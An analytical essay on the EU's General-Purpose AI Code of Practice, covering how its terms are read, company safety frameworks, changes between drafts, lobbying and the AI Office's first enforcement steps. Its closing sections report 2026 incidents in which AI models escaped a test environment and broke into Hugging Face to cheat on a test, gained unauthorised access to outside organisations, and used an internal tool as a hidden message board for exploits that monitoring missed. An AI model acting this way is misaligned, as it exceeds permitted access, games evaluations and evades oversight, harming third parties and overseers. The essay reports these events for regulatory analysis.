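Suppose five developers all block chemical-weapons requests with a filter that looks for suspicious words. Then a university publishes a filter that catches twice as many such requests. The word filter is still best practice, because the five developers accept it, but the university's filter is now the state of the art. The Code's recital on appropriate measures makes the state of the art the usual minimum, so the developers would often have to switch unless the word filter could conclusively rule out the risk. Hand reasoned similarly about the tugs without radios.

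The word "often" in the recital allows exceptions, and a company could argue that the better filter is not "necessary". Developers may also keep their best methods secret, leaving the AI Office unaware of how far the forefront has advanced. The minimum is firmer where the measures themselves include the words "at least state-of-the-art", as they do for evaluations and risk estimation. The measure on safeguards such as filters requires only that they be appropriate, which includes being robust enough to withstand users who try to get around them.

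The Code defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so everything listed after it is compulsory, while items listed after "examples are" are suggestions. A company must therefore plan for all the attackers listed in the security commitment, because that list follows "including". It may choose safety measures other than those listed, because they are given as examples.

Another recital requires everyone to interpret the Code in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This purposive interpretation makes it harder to evade the Code on a technicality. Suppose a developer that wants to avoid outside testers keeps a call for applicants open for 20 business days on a page that nobody visits, offers two days of access, and reports that no one qualified applied. The exception might cover this if read literally, but it is meant for a real shortage of evaluators, and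 this developer created the shortage itself.

The objective doesn't always mean more work for companies. Other recitals make the effort proportionate to the risk and allow smaller companies simpler ways to comply. The recital on interpretation also requires people to read the Code in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office, so the office can tighten or loosen the meaning of "adequate access" without amending the Code. Lawmakers left detail to the Code's drafters, who have in turn left part of it to a regulator.

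### How companies have filled the gaps

Some developers had safety policies before they had any legal duty to write one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the Code with company policies, lists a published framework for five of its eight companies, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The five companies wrote their frameworks voluntarily and for their own purposes, so documents written with the Code in mind give a better idea of what companies do with the choices it leaves them.

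*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It follows the Code's headings and fills in sample tiers, with a warning that the Code does not prescribe them. In the August version, a model reaches the tier for cyberattacks when it can succeed half of the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Anyone with the challenges and access to the model could check whether it meets this threshold.

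METR also wrote in the November version that it didn't believe its example was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that copied the document and filled in every section might still fall short. Only an official who knew the field could tell whether it did, and the AI Office has few such officials.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, is both the public summary of the framework it wrote for the Code and its framework under California's SB 53. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives a beginner with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021.

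The fixed 2021 baseline is demanding because small increases add up across releases. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before it, every release might add too little to cross the threshold. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which makes the "appropriate" safety margin somewhat more concrete.

OpenAI's tiers, however, are less precise than METR's example. Its second tier for cyberattacks describes a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, and two experts could easily disagree about whether a model does so. OpenAI runs tests with thresholds set in advance, but its final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Code requires measurable tiers, and OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable. It may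 have more exact ones in the confidential version, but an outsider can't verify that from the public text.

Because the Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, OpenAI had less to decide. Its framework sets no deadlines of its own and says only that OpenAI will report "within the required deadlines". If the Code had just said "promptly", OpenAI would have had to choose a deadline itself or repeat the word.

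A fixed requirement also makes a shortfall easier to see. Signatories must use tiers for the four risks that the Code names, including harmful manipulation, though they may use something else for some other risks. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three named risks. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing beforehand, and it may be right. Alternative methods are welcome under the Code's recitals, but only if a company can demonstrate results that are at least as good. On the public text alone, OpenAI seems not to have done what the Code requires here, and reaching that conclusion takes no expertise in manipulation. Showing that its tiers for cyberattacks fall short would take a long technical argument.

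OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside the new one, for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic makes a similar division: its *Voluntary Commitments* describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go further than the law or differ from it. This is understandable, since a promise is riskier to make when a regulator can check it. But if a practice appears only in the voluntary document, the company can probably drop it without sending the AI Office a record of the change.

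## What the EU Code lost and gained between drafts

The Code settles many questions that Article 55 left open. But campaigners who followed the drafting mostly compared it with its earlier drafts, and many concluded that it had become weaker. The chairs published three drafts before the final text, so readers can check. A draft is an imperfect baseline, because drafters may include a measure only to see how people react. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warned that they might add, remove or modify measures. If a measure disappeared, the drafters changed their minds, but establishing why requires other evidence.

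### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of the four working groups for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests at stake. One group covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for models with systemic risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

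About 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. The chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had two weeks to respond to the first draft, less than four weeks over Christmas for the second, and 19 days for the third. A company with a legal department can meet such deadlines much more easily than a campaign group with one person following the process.

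The chairs also met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament, and held separate workshops for the companies that build the models. The workshops made sense because these companies would have to carry out the measures and knew things about their models that nobody else did. To keep the process transparent, the European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that all participants would receive the minutes.

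### Unequal access

Complaints about the process came to focus mainly on the workshops. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, relied on interviews with insiders and lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and some of their sources were anonymous, but many of the details are concrete.

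By the investigators' account, the drafting involved nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees to the provider workshops. The other 350 or so organisations took part in working group meetings and large plenary sessions. They had to submit questions beforehand and could vote for other people's, and the office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. The investigators' sources said they never received the promised minutes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled the organisers telling them that only minor changes were still possible.

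Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but they hardly had more influence, since they couldn't unmute themselves and the developers were talking to the chairs.

The investigators also looked at the three consultancies that supported the AI Office. Wavestone, the lead firm, had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant to French companies, and the other two also had ties to model providers. According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. Chairs with hundreds of submissions to read could have relied heavily on such summaries, but the investigators reported no case of a slanted one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said the ties were not automatically a conflict of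 interest but could be a problem democratically.

The Commission and the AI Office had not answered the investigators' questions by the time of publication. A month and a half earlier, however, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) had announced that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models. The organisers apparently knew that these groups needed to be heard more, but acted late.

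Experts in the working groups noticed a clear loss of transparency from around the third draft, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. This fits Nemitz and Oueslati's accusation, made shortly before the final text came out, that a few American companies had exclusive access to the latest version. Torchio and Goodger still thought the Commission had mostly managed the drafting skilfully.

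Better access gave companies an opportunity to weaken the Code. Whether they succeeded depends on what happened to the text.

### The four versions side by side

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March, and the final text on 10 July. The last row of the table counts only the commitments for models with systemic risk, which the November draft called measures.

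| Feature | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Planned | Preliminary examples | None | None |
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination moves to a secondary list | Four, without discrimination |
| External evaluation before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Only for some risks | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exceptions |
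| Security target | None | RAND level 3 | At least RAND level 3 "or equivalent" | Certain kinds of attacker, no RAND level |
| Incident reports | "without undue delay" | "without undue delay" | "without undue delay", with details in separate measures | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protection | The same, with a list of duties from EU law | No retaliation, and a yearly reminder of any AI Office mailbox | Examples of a "healthy risk culture" |
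| Safety commitments | 17 | 19 | 16 | 10 |

### Fewer commitments, but mostly the same work

The chairs nearly halved the number of safety commitments after December (last row), but much of this was editing rather than dilution. The December draft had four separate commitments for identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them and collecting evidence, and the final text covers the same work in three.

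The drafters removed the separate commitment on companies' assessments of their own frameworks, but kept the duty as part of the first commitment. Torchio and Goodger list these assessments among the removals. A signatory must still check every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt its framework, whether the framework is adequate and whether staff are following it. The interval was a year in November, six months in December and a year again in July, so the July interval is a loss only compared with the December draft.

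After the November draft, the chairs also moved automated AI research from its own place in the list of risks to loss of human oversight, where it appeared in the December draft. The final definition of loss of control still covers models that create or improve other models on their own.

Removing the performance indicators was a substantive change, because the chairs had planned from the start to attach indicators to the Code's measures so that officials could check compliance. But the loss mattered less than it sounds, because many of the examples in the December draft would have been easy to satisfy. One was the percentage of commitments for which a company's framework described a procedure, with a target of 100%. A developer that tested its models with ten easy questions could have scored 100% by describing that procedure along with the others.

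Other indicators had more substance. One gave outside testers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request, and another let them publish their findings after 60 days. In March the chairs dropped all the indicators and wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The final text made the right to publish a rule and shortened the wait to 30 business days, or about six weeks, but it did not restore the deadline for giving testers access.

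### What disappeared

One loss affects how much risk a company may accept. The December draft told companies to define their risk tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale", and to follow any AI Office guidance on which level was unacceptable. These requirements might have settled the case of the two hypothetical developers whose different tiers led them to opposite decisions about the same model. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs explained that they had removed the common scale because it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers differently. They could also have resolved the contradiction by limiting that freedom.

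The chairs also cut back what the AI Office learns before a model's release. The March draft required a company to send the office an assessment of each new model within four weeks of notifying the office that the model would count as having systemic risk. The assessment had to cover the model's expected capabilities, the planned safeguards and any risks that might arise during development, for instance from security too weak for such a capable model. If those risks were significant, the company had to send updates as development went on.

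The final text has no such assessment. Companies must still run lighter tests during development, but the full Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. Torchio and Goodger call this dangerous because regulators may discover a new risk too late, and they recommend requiring interim reports before release. This loss probably weakened supervision more than any other between March and July. It matters particularly when a company uses a model internally for months before selling it.

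The Code also lost a commitment to protect whistleblowers, although the effect is harder to judge. EU law already protects people who report infringements of the AI Act, and the long list of duties in the December draft mostly repeated that law. The March draft was shorter but went further by barring retaliation against any worker who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. This mattered because an engineer might know that a model is dangerous without knowing whether the company has broken the law. In the final text, the ban on retaliation is only one of several examples of a healthy risk culture. Torchio and Goodger are therefore right that the Code's own protection is gone, but the law still protects people who report infringements.

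The November draft was inconsistent about near misses, in which a serious incident almost happens. One passage required companies to report them, but the commitment above it mentioned only serious incidents. The chairs noticed the discrepancy and resolved it in December by weakening the stricter passage, so that it only encouraged companies to report near misses. Under the final Code, a company includes data on near misses in its report if they seem connected to an actual incident.

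### What came back or became stricter

The rules on external evaluation changed direction the most. In November the chairs called for independent testing before release, but asked participants when it would be appropriate. In December they limited it to cases where a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or where the company lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself. A capable company whose model resembled a rival's could have relied entirely on its own staff.

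In March the chairs made outside assessment the normal requirement, and in July they kept it, with the exceptions for similarly safe models and for a shortage of evaluators. The March draft required outsiders to assess the risks, which included testing the model, but the final text requires them only to do the testing. The final requirement is still much stronger than the December one.

The fixed schedule for repeating risk assessments also disappeared and returned. The November draft required companies to rerun relevant tests at least every six months. In March the chairs dropped the schedule so that the Code would not "create unnecessary work", and instead required companies to update their reports only after a material change. The July text restored a six-month limit for each company's most capable models, with exceptions, for example if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not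 changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month.

The incident reporting rules became stricter in almost every respect. The December draft left companies to work out what counted as undue delay, while the final text sets four deadlines. It also requires companies to keep incident records for five years, up from 12 months.

The November draft would also have let a company proceed with a model against its own rules if it presented a cost-benefit analysis, a loophole that few critics of the final text mention. The December draft's rules on proceeding dropped this option, and the final text allows a company to proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable.

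The security target both gained and lost detail. The November draft set no target. In December the chairs adopted level 3 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, and in March they described this level as protection against insiders and against well-resourced attackers without government backing. The final text doesn't name a level, but it requires protection against the same two groups and describes the outside attackers in some detail. The chairs also made the individual safeguards firmer again. In March, safeguards such as a register of every device that stores the model were "illustrative examples". Now a company that leaves one out must use an alternative that achieves the same purpose.

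The final Code dropped two parts of the March draft's security rules. The March draft required companies to work towards RAND's security level 4 if they foresaw more capable attackers, which in the December draft meant governments. Under the final Code, each company decides whether such an attacker is "expected". The March rules also protected training code and unpublished algorithmic insights, which could help a thief rebuild a model without stealing it. The final rules concentrate on the model and its physical infrastructure, as Article 55 does, so the drafters may simply have returned to the wording of the Act.

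### Discrimination moves down the list

The most disputed change concerned fundamental rights. The November and December drafts required every signatory to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The March draft moved it to a secondary list of risks for "potential consideration". Companies had to assess a risk on that list only if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

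That month, eight current and former members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, expressing "great concern", Corporate Europe Observatory reports. They had a good argument from the text, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. But the definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and much weaker software can also discriminate against job applicants. The negotiators were well placed to say what they had meant the Act to cover, but not why the drafters had changed the list.

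The final text restores some of what earlier drafts lost. Under the European Commission's safety chapter, companies must list possible systemic risks across five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. In doing so, they must draw on examples such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and child sexual abuse material. The March draft required companies to consider such risks only "as appropriate".

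Suppose a model ranks job applicants and marks down people with foreign names. Under the December draft, its developer had to assess discrimination regardless of its own view. Under the final Code, the developer must consider discrimination, but it may conclude that older models did the same, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It must explain in the Model Report how it reached its conclusions, so the AI Office can object. The final Code still makes four risks compulsory for everyone, and discrimination isn't one of them, so Torchio and Goodger are too generous when they welcome it on the grounds that it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

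The November draft already ranked risks, with a compulsory list followed by other risks that companies "may" identify. Corporate Europe Observatory and Torchio and Goodger both date this hierarchy to the December draft, which separated systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration". These critics exaggerate the change. The December draft was slightly stricter than the November one, because companies had to commit to considering the additional risks.

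### Did company requests cause the changes?

The investigators' best evidence is that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for discrimination to move to the optional list before the March draft moved it. The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated, but it can't establish that the drafters acted because of them. The drafters may have acted because of the limits in the Act's definition. They may also have found the companies' legal argument convincing, in which case lobbying would still have affected the text, but through persuasion rather than pressure.

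Measuring influence also requires knowing how often companies asked for something and didn't get it. Suppose companies request 40 changes and the chairs make 12. If the chairs would have made nine of those anyway, because other participants wanted them or because the draft contradicted itself, lobbying explains only three. An investigator who lists the 12 matches can't tell whether lobbying caused three of them or all 12.

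In their notes to the December and March drafts, the chairs often attribute a change to "stakeholders" without saying which ones, but in a few places they name the providers. In December they wrote that providers considered outside assessment onerous, thought there were too few qualified assessors, and feared it would become a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing, and some respondents wanted no obligation at all. The chairs wrote that they had narrowed the requirement "to address these concerns", which confirms that companies' objections affected the text.

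But the concession lasted less than three months. The demand for purely voluntary assessment failed, and external evaluation became one of the Code's stronger requirements, even though the US Chamber of Commerce had also publicly attacked it. This should count against the critics' theory that industry prevails in drafting, although it is only one case and the two exceptions weaken it.

Providers were more successful on timing. They worried that sending the AI Office a Model Report before release would imply that they needed its approval. In response, the chairs clarified in December that the report was due on release, and in July they allowed companies acting in good faith to send it late. The same worry could explain why the separate pre-release assessment disappeared after March, but I know of no document that connects the two.

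Companies pushed hardest on copyright, and the text moved furthest towards them there. One person at a non-profit told the investigators that the resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft objected that the early drafts would make them prove their own compliance. By March, a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data obtained from others had become a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about how the data was collected. The November draft required companies that also run search engines to ensure that websites blocking their data-gathering software did not become harder to find, but the March draft only encouraged them to do so.

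The largest concessions came where companies pressed hardest, which suggests that they had some influence. But the investigators overstate the pattern. They write that a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright gave way to "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. The March draft contains both, although the ban doesn't apply to free and open-source models. Some copyright duties also became firmer. In November the chairs encouraged companies to name a contact for authors and other rights holders and to handle their complaints, and the March draft required both.

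Pressure may also have reached the drafters through politicians. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The chairs were formally independent, but they knew that the Commission would have to approve their text and that companies could refuse to sign it. A civil society representative told the investigators that the drafters didn't want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

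There is little evidence that companies influenced other changes. The investigators cite no company request to drop the performance indicators or the whistleblowing commitment. Companies may well have wanted both removed, but the chairs were also trying to shorten the text, and EU law already covered much of what the whistleblowing commitment required.

The changes made after March are the hardest to explain, because the final chapter lacks the notes on changes that accompanied earlier drafts, and Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation before the final text existed. In those four months the Code lost the assessment before release, the commitment not to retaliate and the named security level, but regained the six-month updates and a firmer duty to look for risks to fundamental rights. If a few American companies did see the text early, they either failed to stop these additions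 or didn't object to them strongly enough.

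## The Code's legal force and its first months of enforcement

The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the AI Act, not for breaking the Code, which is a voluntary account of how to comply with the Act. The commitments that survived the drafting therefore matter only as far as the Commission can connect them to a duty in the Act.

A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the Code states in its objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could decide that a company kept every commitment but did not comply with Article 55, or that it dropped a measure but met the Act's requirements in another way. For instance, OpenAI has published no risk tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires signatories to have them. The AI Office could use this to argue that OpenAI has not assessed the risk properly,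 but the Commission would still have to prove a breach of Article 55 before imposing a fine.

When the Code came out, the Commission promised signatories "reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty", as Verdict reported. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

Under Article 55, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that doesn't sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The article doesn't list what would count. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the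 AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

A company that hasn't signed the Code must comply with the Act, not with the Code's chapters. But if it has to explain every difference between its practices and the Code, it will probably use the Code as a checklist anyway.

### Who has signed

Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, so the Code covers most of the leading Western developers, though not Meta.

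xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter in the summer of 2025 and objected to the rest, particularly the provisions on copyright. For transparency and copyright it is therefore in the same position as Meta and has to show other adequate means.

xAI's choice is a little awkward for anyone who expects companies to resist safety duties most. The safety chapter is by far the longest and asks for outside testers, incident reports and limits on release, yet xAI accepted it and refused the copyright chapter. Companies also pushed hardest on copyright during the drafting. They may simply face larger bills for copyright than for safety, or they may have noticed that the safety chapter lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

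### The Commission's fallback powers

Lawmakers did not want the detail to depend entirely on whether companies would sign a code. Article 56 originally let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". It also let the Commission write common rules if no adequate code existed. The Commission appears never to have used either power.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, removed the power to grant general validity. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers reasoned that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. This is slightly circular, since formal approval might have given a code more effect. It is hard to say how much more, because the Act never specified what general validity would mean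 for a company that had not signed.

Article 55 still refers to companies that do not follow an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one was deleted. The amendment's introductory text lets providers rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and a court would probably interpret the article accordingly.

The Commission still has the power to write common rules through an implementing act, which is potentially much stronger than the Code because it would bind Meta as well as the signatories. The Commission may use this power only if the drafters could not finish a code by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The drafters finished in time. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, consider the Code adequate, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

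Neither condition depends on how many companies have signed the Code. If half the signatories withdrew, its text would be as adequate as before, and the Commission could not respond by making it compulsory. The Commission would first have to conclude that the Code was inadequate, which would embarrass it and undercut the companies that had relied on the Code in good faith. It might still reach that conclusion eventually, since Article 56 requires it to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives, and it could justify the finding if advances in testing methods had made the Code outdated.

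### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, and that supervision until then had been very cooperative.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, lists the subjects of the Commission's requests. The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

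Several of these questions fit the Code better than the Act. The Code covers both outside evaluators and AI models that copy themselves out of a developer's systems without permission, while Article 55 mentions neither. So the Code has at least given officials specific things to ask about, as its defenders predicted.

The answers could also settle what the Code left open, such as what counts as "adequate" access for evaluators. Suppose five developers reply that they give outsiders a month with a version of the model that has no safeguards, and a sixth gives them two days with the public version. The AI Office can then ask the sixth why two days are enough, citing the other five instead of relying on its own opinion of what evaluators need. If all six give two days, the companies can use the comparison to argue that two days are enough.

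At the same time, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. These companies were much easier to identify, because an official can check in an afternoon who has published no summary but needs longer to judge whether a company's defences against theft are adequate. The Commission could therefore start the copyright inquiry with a list of apparent breaches, while on safety it had to start by asking companies what they do. The number of letters doesn't prove that precise duties get more enforcement, because far more companies have copyright duties than safety duties.

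A company that ignores a request can expect another, then a fine for failing to answer. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk. The law firm WSGR notes that in serious cases the Commission can ask a company to withdraw or recall the model.

Officials will have sources of information besides what companies send them. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The whistleblower tool partly makes up for the commitment on whistleblowers that the drafters removed from the Code after March 2025, but it does not protect its users from dismissal.

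### Questions about the break-ins

By August the Commission had a particular reason to ask about security. During an internal cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records that they did so to cheat on the test and that no customer data was stolen. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

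On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Five days earlier, Virkkunen had told the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise on the Act, that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

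The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

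These questions are more pointed than the ones from August, which suggests that the AI Office is following up properly. But four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still asking two companies how many incidents they had experienced, presumably because it had no way to count them itself.

By early December the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, orders to providers or fines under its new powers. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, especially when lawyers dispute whether the law applies. Still, no company is yet known to have been fined for breaching an open-ended duty in Article 55, and a case of that kind would be the strongest evidence against the critics of deferral.

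### Thirty-six people

According to Stan, the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people when enforcement began. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100.

Whether 36 people are too few depends on how many models there are. At about 220 working days a year each, they have some 7,900 days in total. If ten developers each release two models a year, that allows nearly 400 days of work for each Model Report. With 200 releases a year, it allows about 40. The time actually available is less, because the same people must also handle incidents, information requests and evaluations, and some of them are not technical staff. So the unit could perhaps supervise today's few leading developers closely, but hardly the hundreds of models that the chairs expected to pass the Act's threshold within a few years.

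In July 2026, the European Union responded to this problem by adding another open-ended duty to the Act. The new sentence entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. The introductory text mentions enough permanent staff with technical expertise but gives no number. A budget committee could therefore call 40 posts adequate, just as a developer could defend a test of ten easy questions.

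In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on how much computing a company has used and what its evaluations found. They also wanted the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, as Uuk reports.

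The letter is right about how the system works. A signatory writes its own framework, sets its own risk tiers, chooses its outside evaluators and describes the results in its own report. The incidents of 2026 also show how little companies themselves may know about what their models are doing. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, drawing on a presentation by OpenAI staff, recounts that several copies of the company's model used an internal software tool as a shared message board, where they posted working exploits for one another. The monitoring system missed this, and it came to light through an unrelated outage about two months later, so even an honest declaration in the meantime would have been wrong.

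But the term "self-declarations" understates the existing checks. The AI Office can request documents and test a model itself. A company that gives misleading answers to a formal request can be fined for that alone. The office mainly lacks the staff to use these powers often. The letter is also not fully independent of earlier critiques of the Code, since Amin Oueslati of The Future Society co-wrote two of them.

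### Does the Act cover testing before release?

More staff would not help if the Act does not apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and both companies' models broke into outside systems during tests.

Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. He argues that Article 2(8) exempts the test because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, and that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. He calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model seems to support his argument, because it excludes models still in research or development, as AKD's *General Purpose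 AI Code of Practice* notes.

The exemption is clearly meant to let researchers train a model to try out an idea without needing a compliance department, and most such models are never used outside the organization that made them. But the lawmakers who wrote it were probably not thinking of tests that end up on someone else's servers.

The wording of Article 55, however, suggests that not everything before a model's release is exempt. It requires providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. If everything before release were exempt, it is not obvious what "development" would add, and European courts generally prefer readings that give each provision a practical effect. A lawyer for a developer could reply that the word would still have an effect, because a company may go on developing a model after release, and because a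 released model may carry a danger that arose in training.

The Commission has already conceded that the exemption cannot be total. Its questions and answers on general-purpose models recognise that some duties of providers relate to the development stage, according to Lexis+, a legal research service. One is the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of the provider learning that it will, which can happen during training. That duty would make no sense if the Act covered nothing before release. But it doesn't follow that the duty to report incidents begins equally early.

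Lawmakers also excluded testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data. An agent that breaks into Hugging Face is acting in the real world, but an escape from a laboratory doesn't fit that definition well.

The best argument that the Act applied to the OpenAI case is that the test involved at least two models, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, may already have been on the European market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that Sol is a released product, available in Europe, so its provider already has duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. If Sol was on the European market at the time of the test, Article 2(8) does not cover Sol's part in it, because the test did not come before Sol's release. Küsters' argument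 would then hold only for the unreleased model.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If a company's next escape involves only an unreleased model, the main ground for requiring a report no longer applies, even though the danger to the outside world is the same or greater. No court has ruled on these questions.

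### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but that doesn't settle whether it had to. A company may report because it believes the Act requires it, because it signed the Code, or because it expects wide press coverage. The Code's recitals make reporting easier, since signatories agree there that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Its silence about other incidents may be more informative. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI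 but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI had also not reported that its agents took over a German-language website to exchange messages.

Accounts of the German website contradict each other. Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed a report about the website. Euractiv's article is probably more reliable, because it appeared ten days later and its reporter had asked the Commission about OpenAI's filings.

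Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act's definition allows. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Agents chatting on a neglected website are hard to fit into any of these categories. Even the Hugging Face break-in fits only with some effort, perhaps as serious harm to property.

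The Code is clearer than the Act here because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that the Act's definition does not name. A signatory whose model breaks into another company's servers would have trouble arguing that the break-in was not such a breach.

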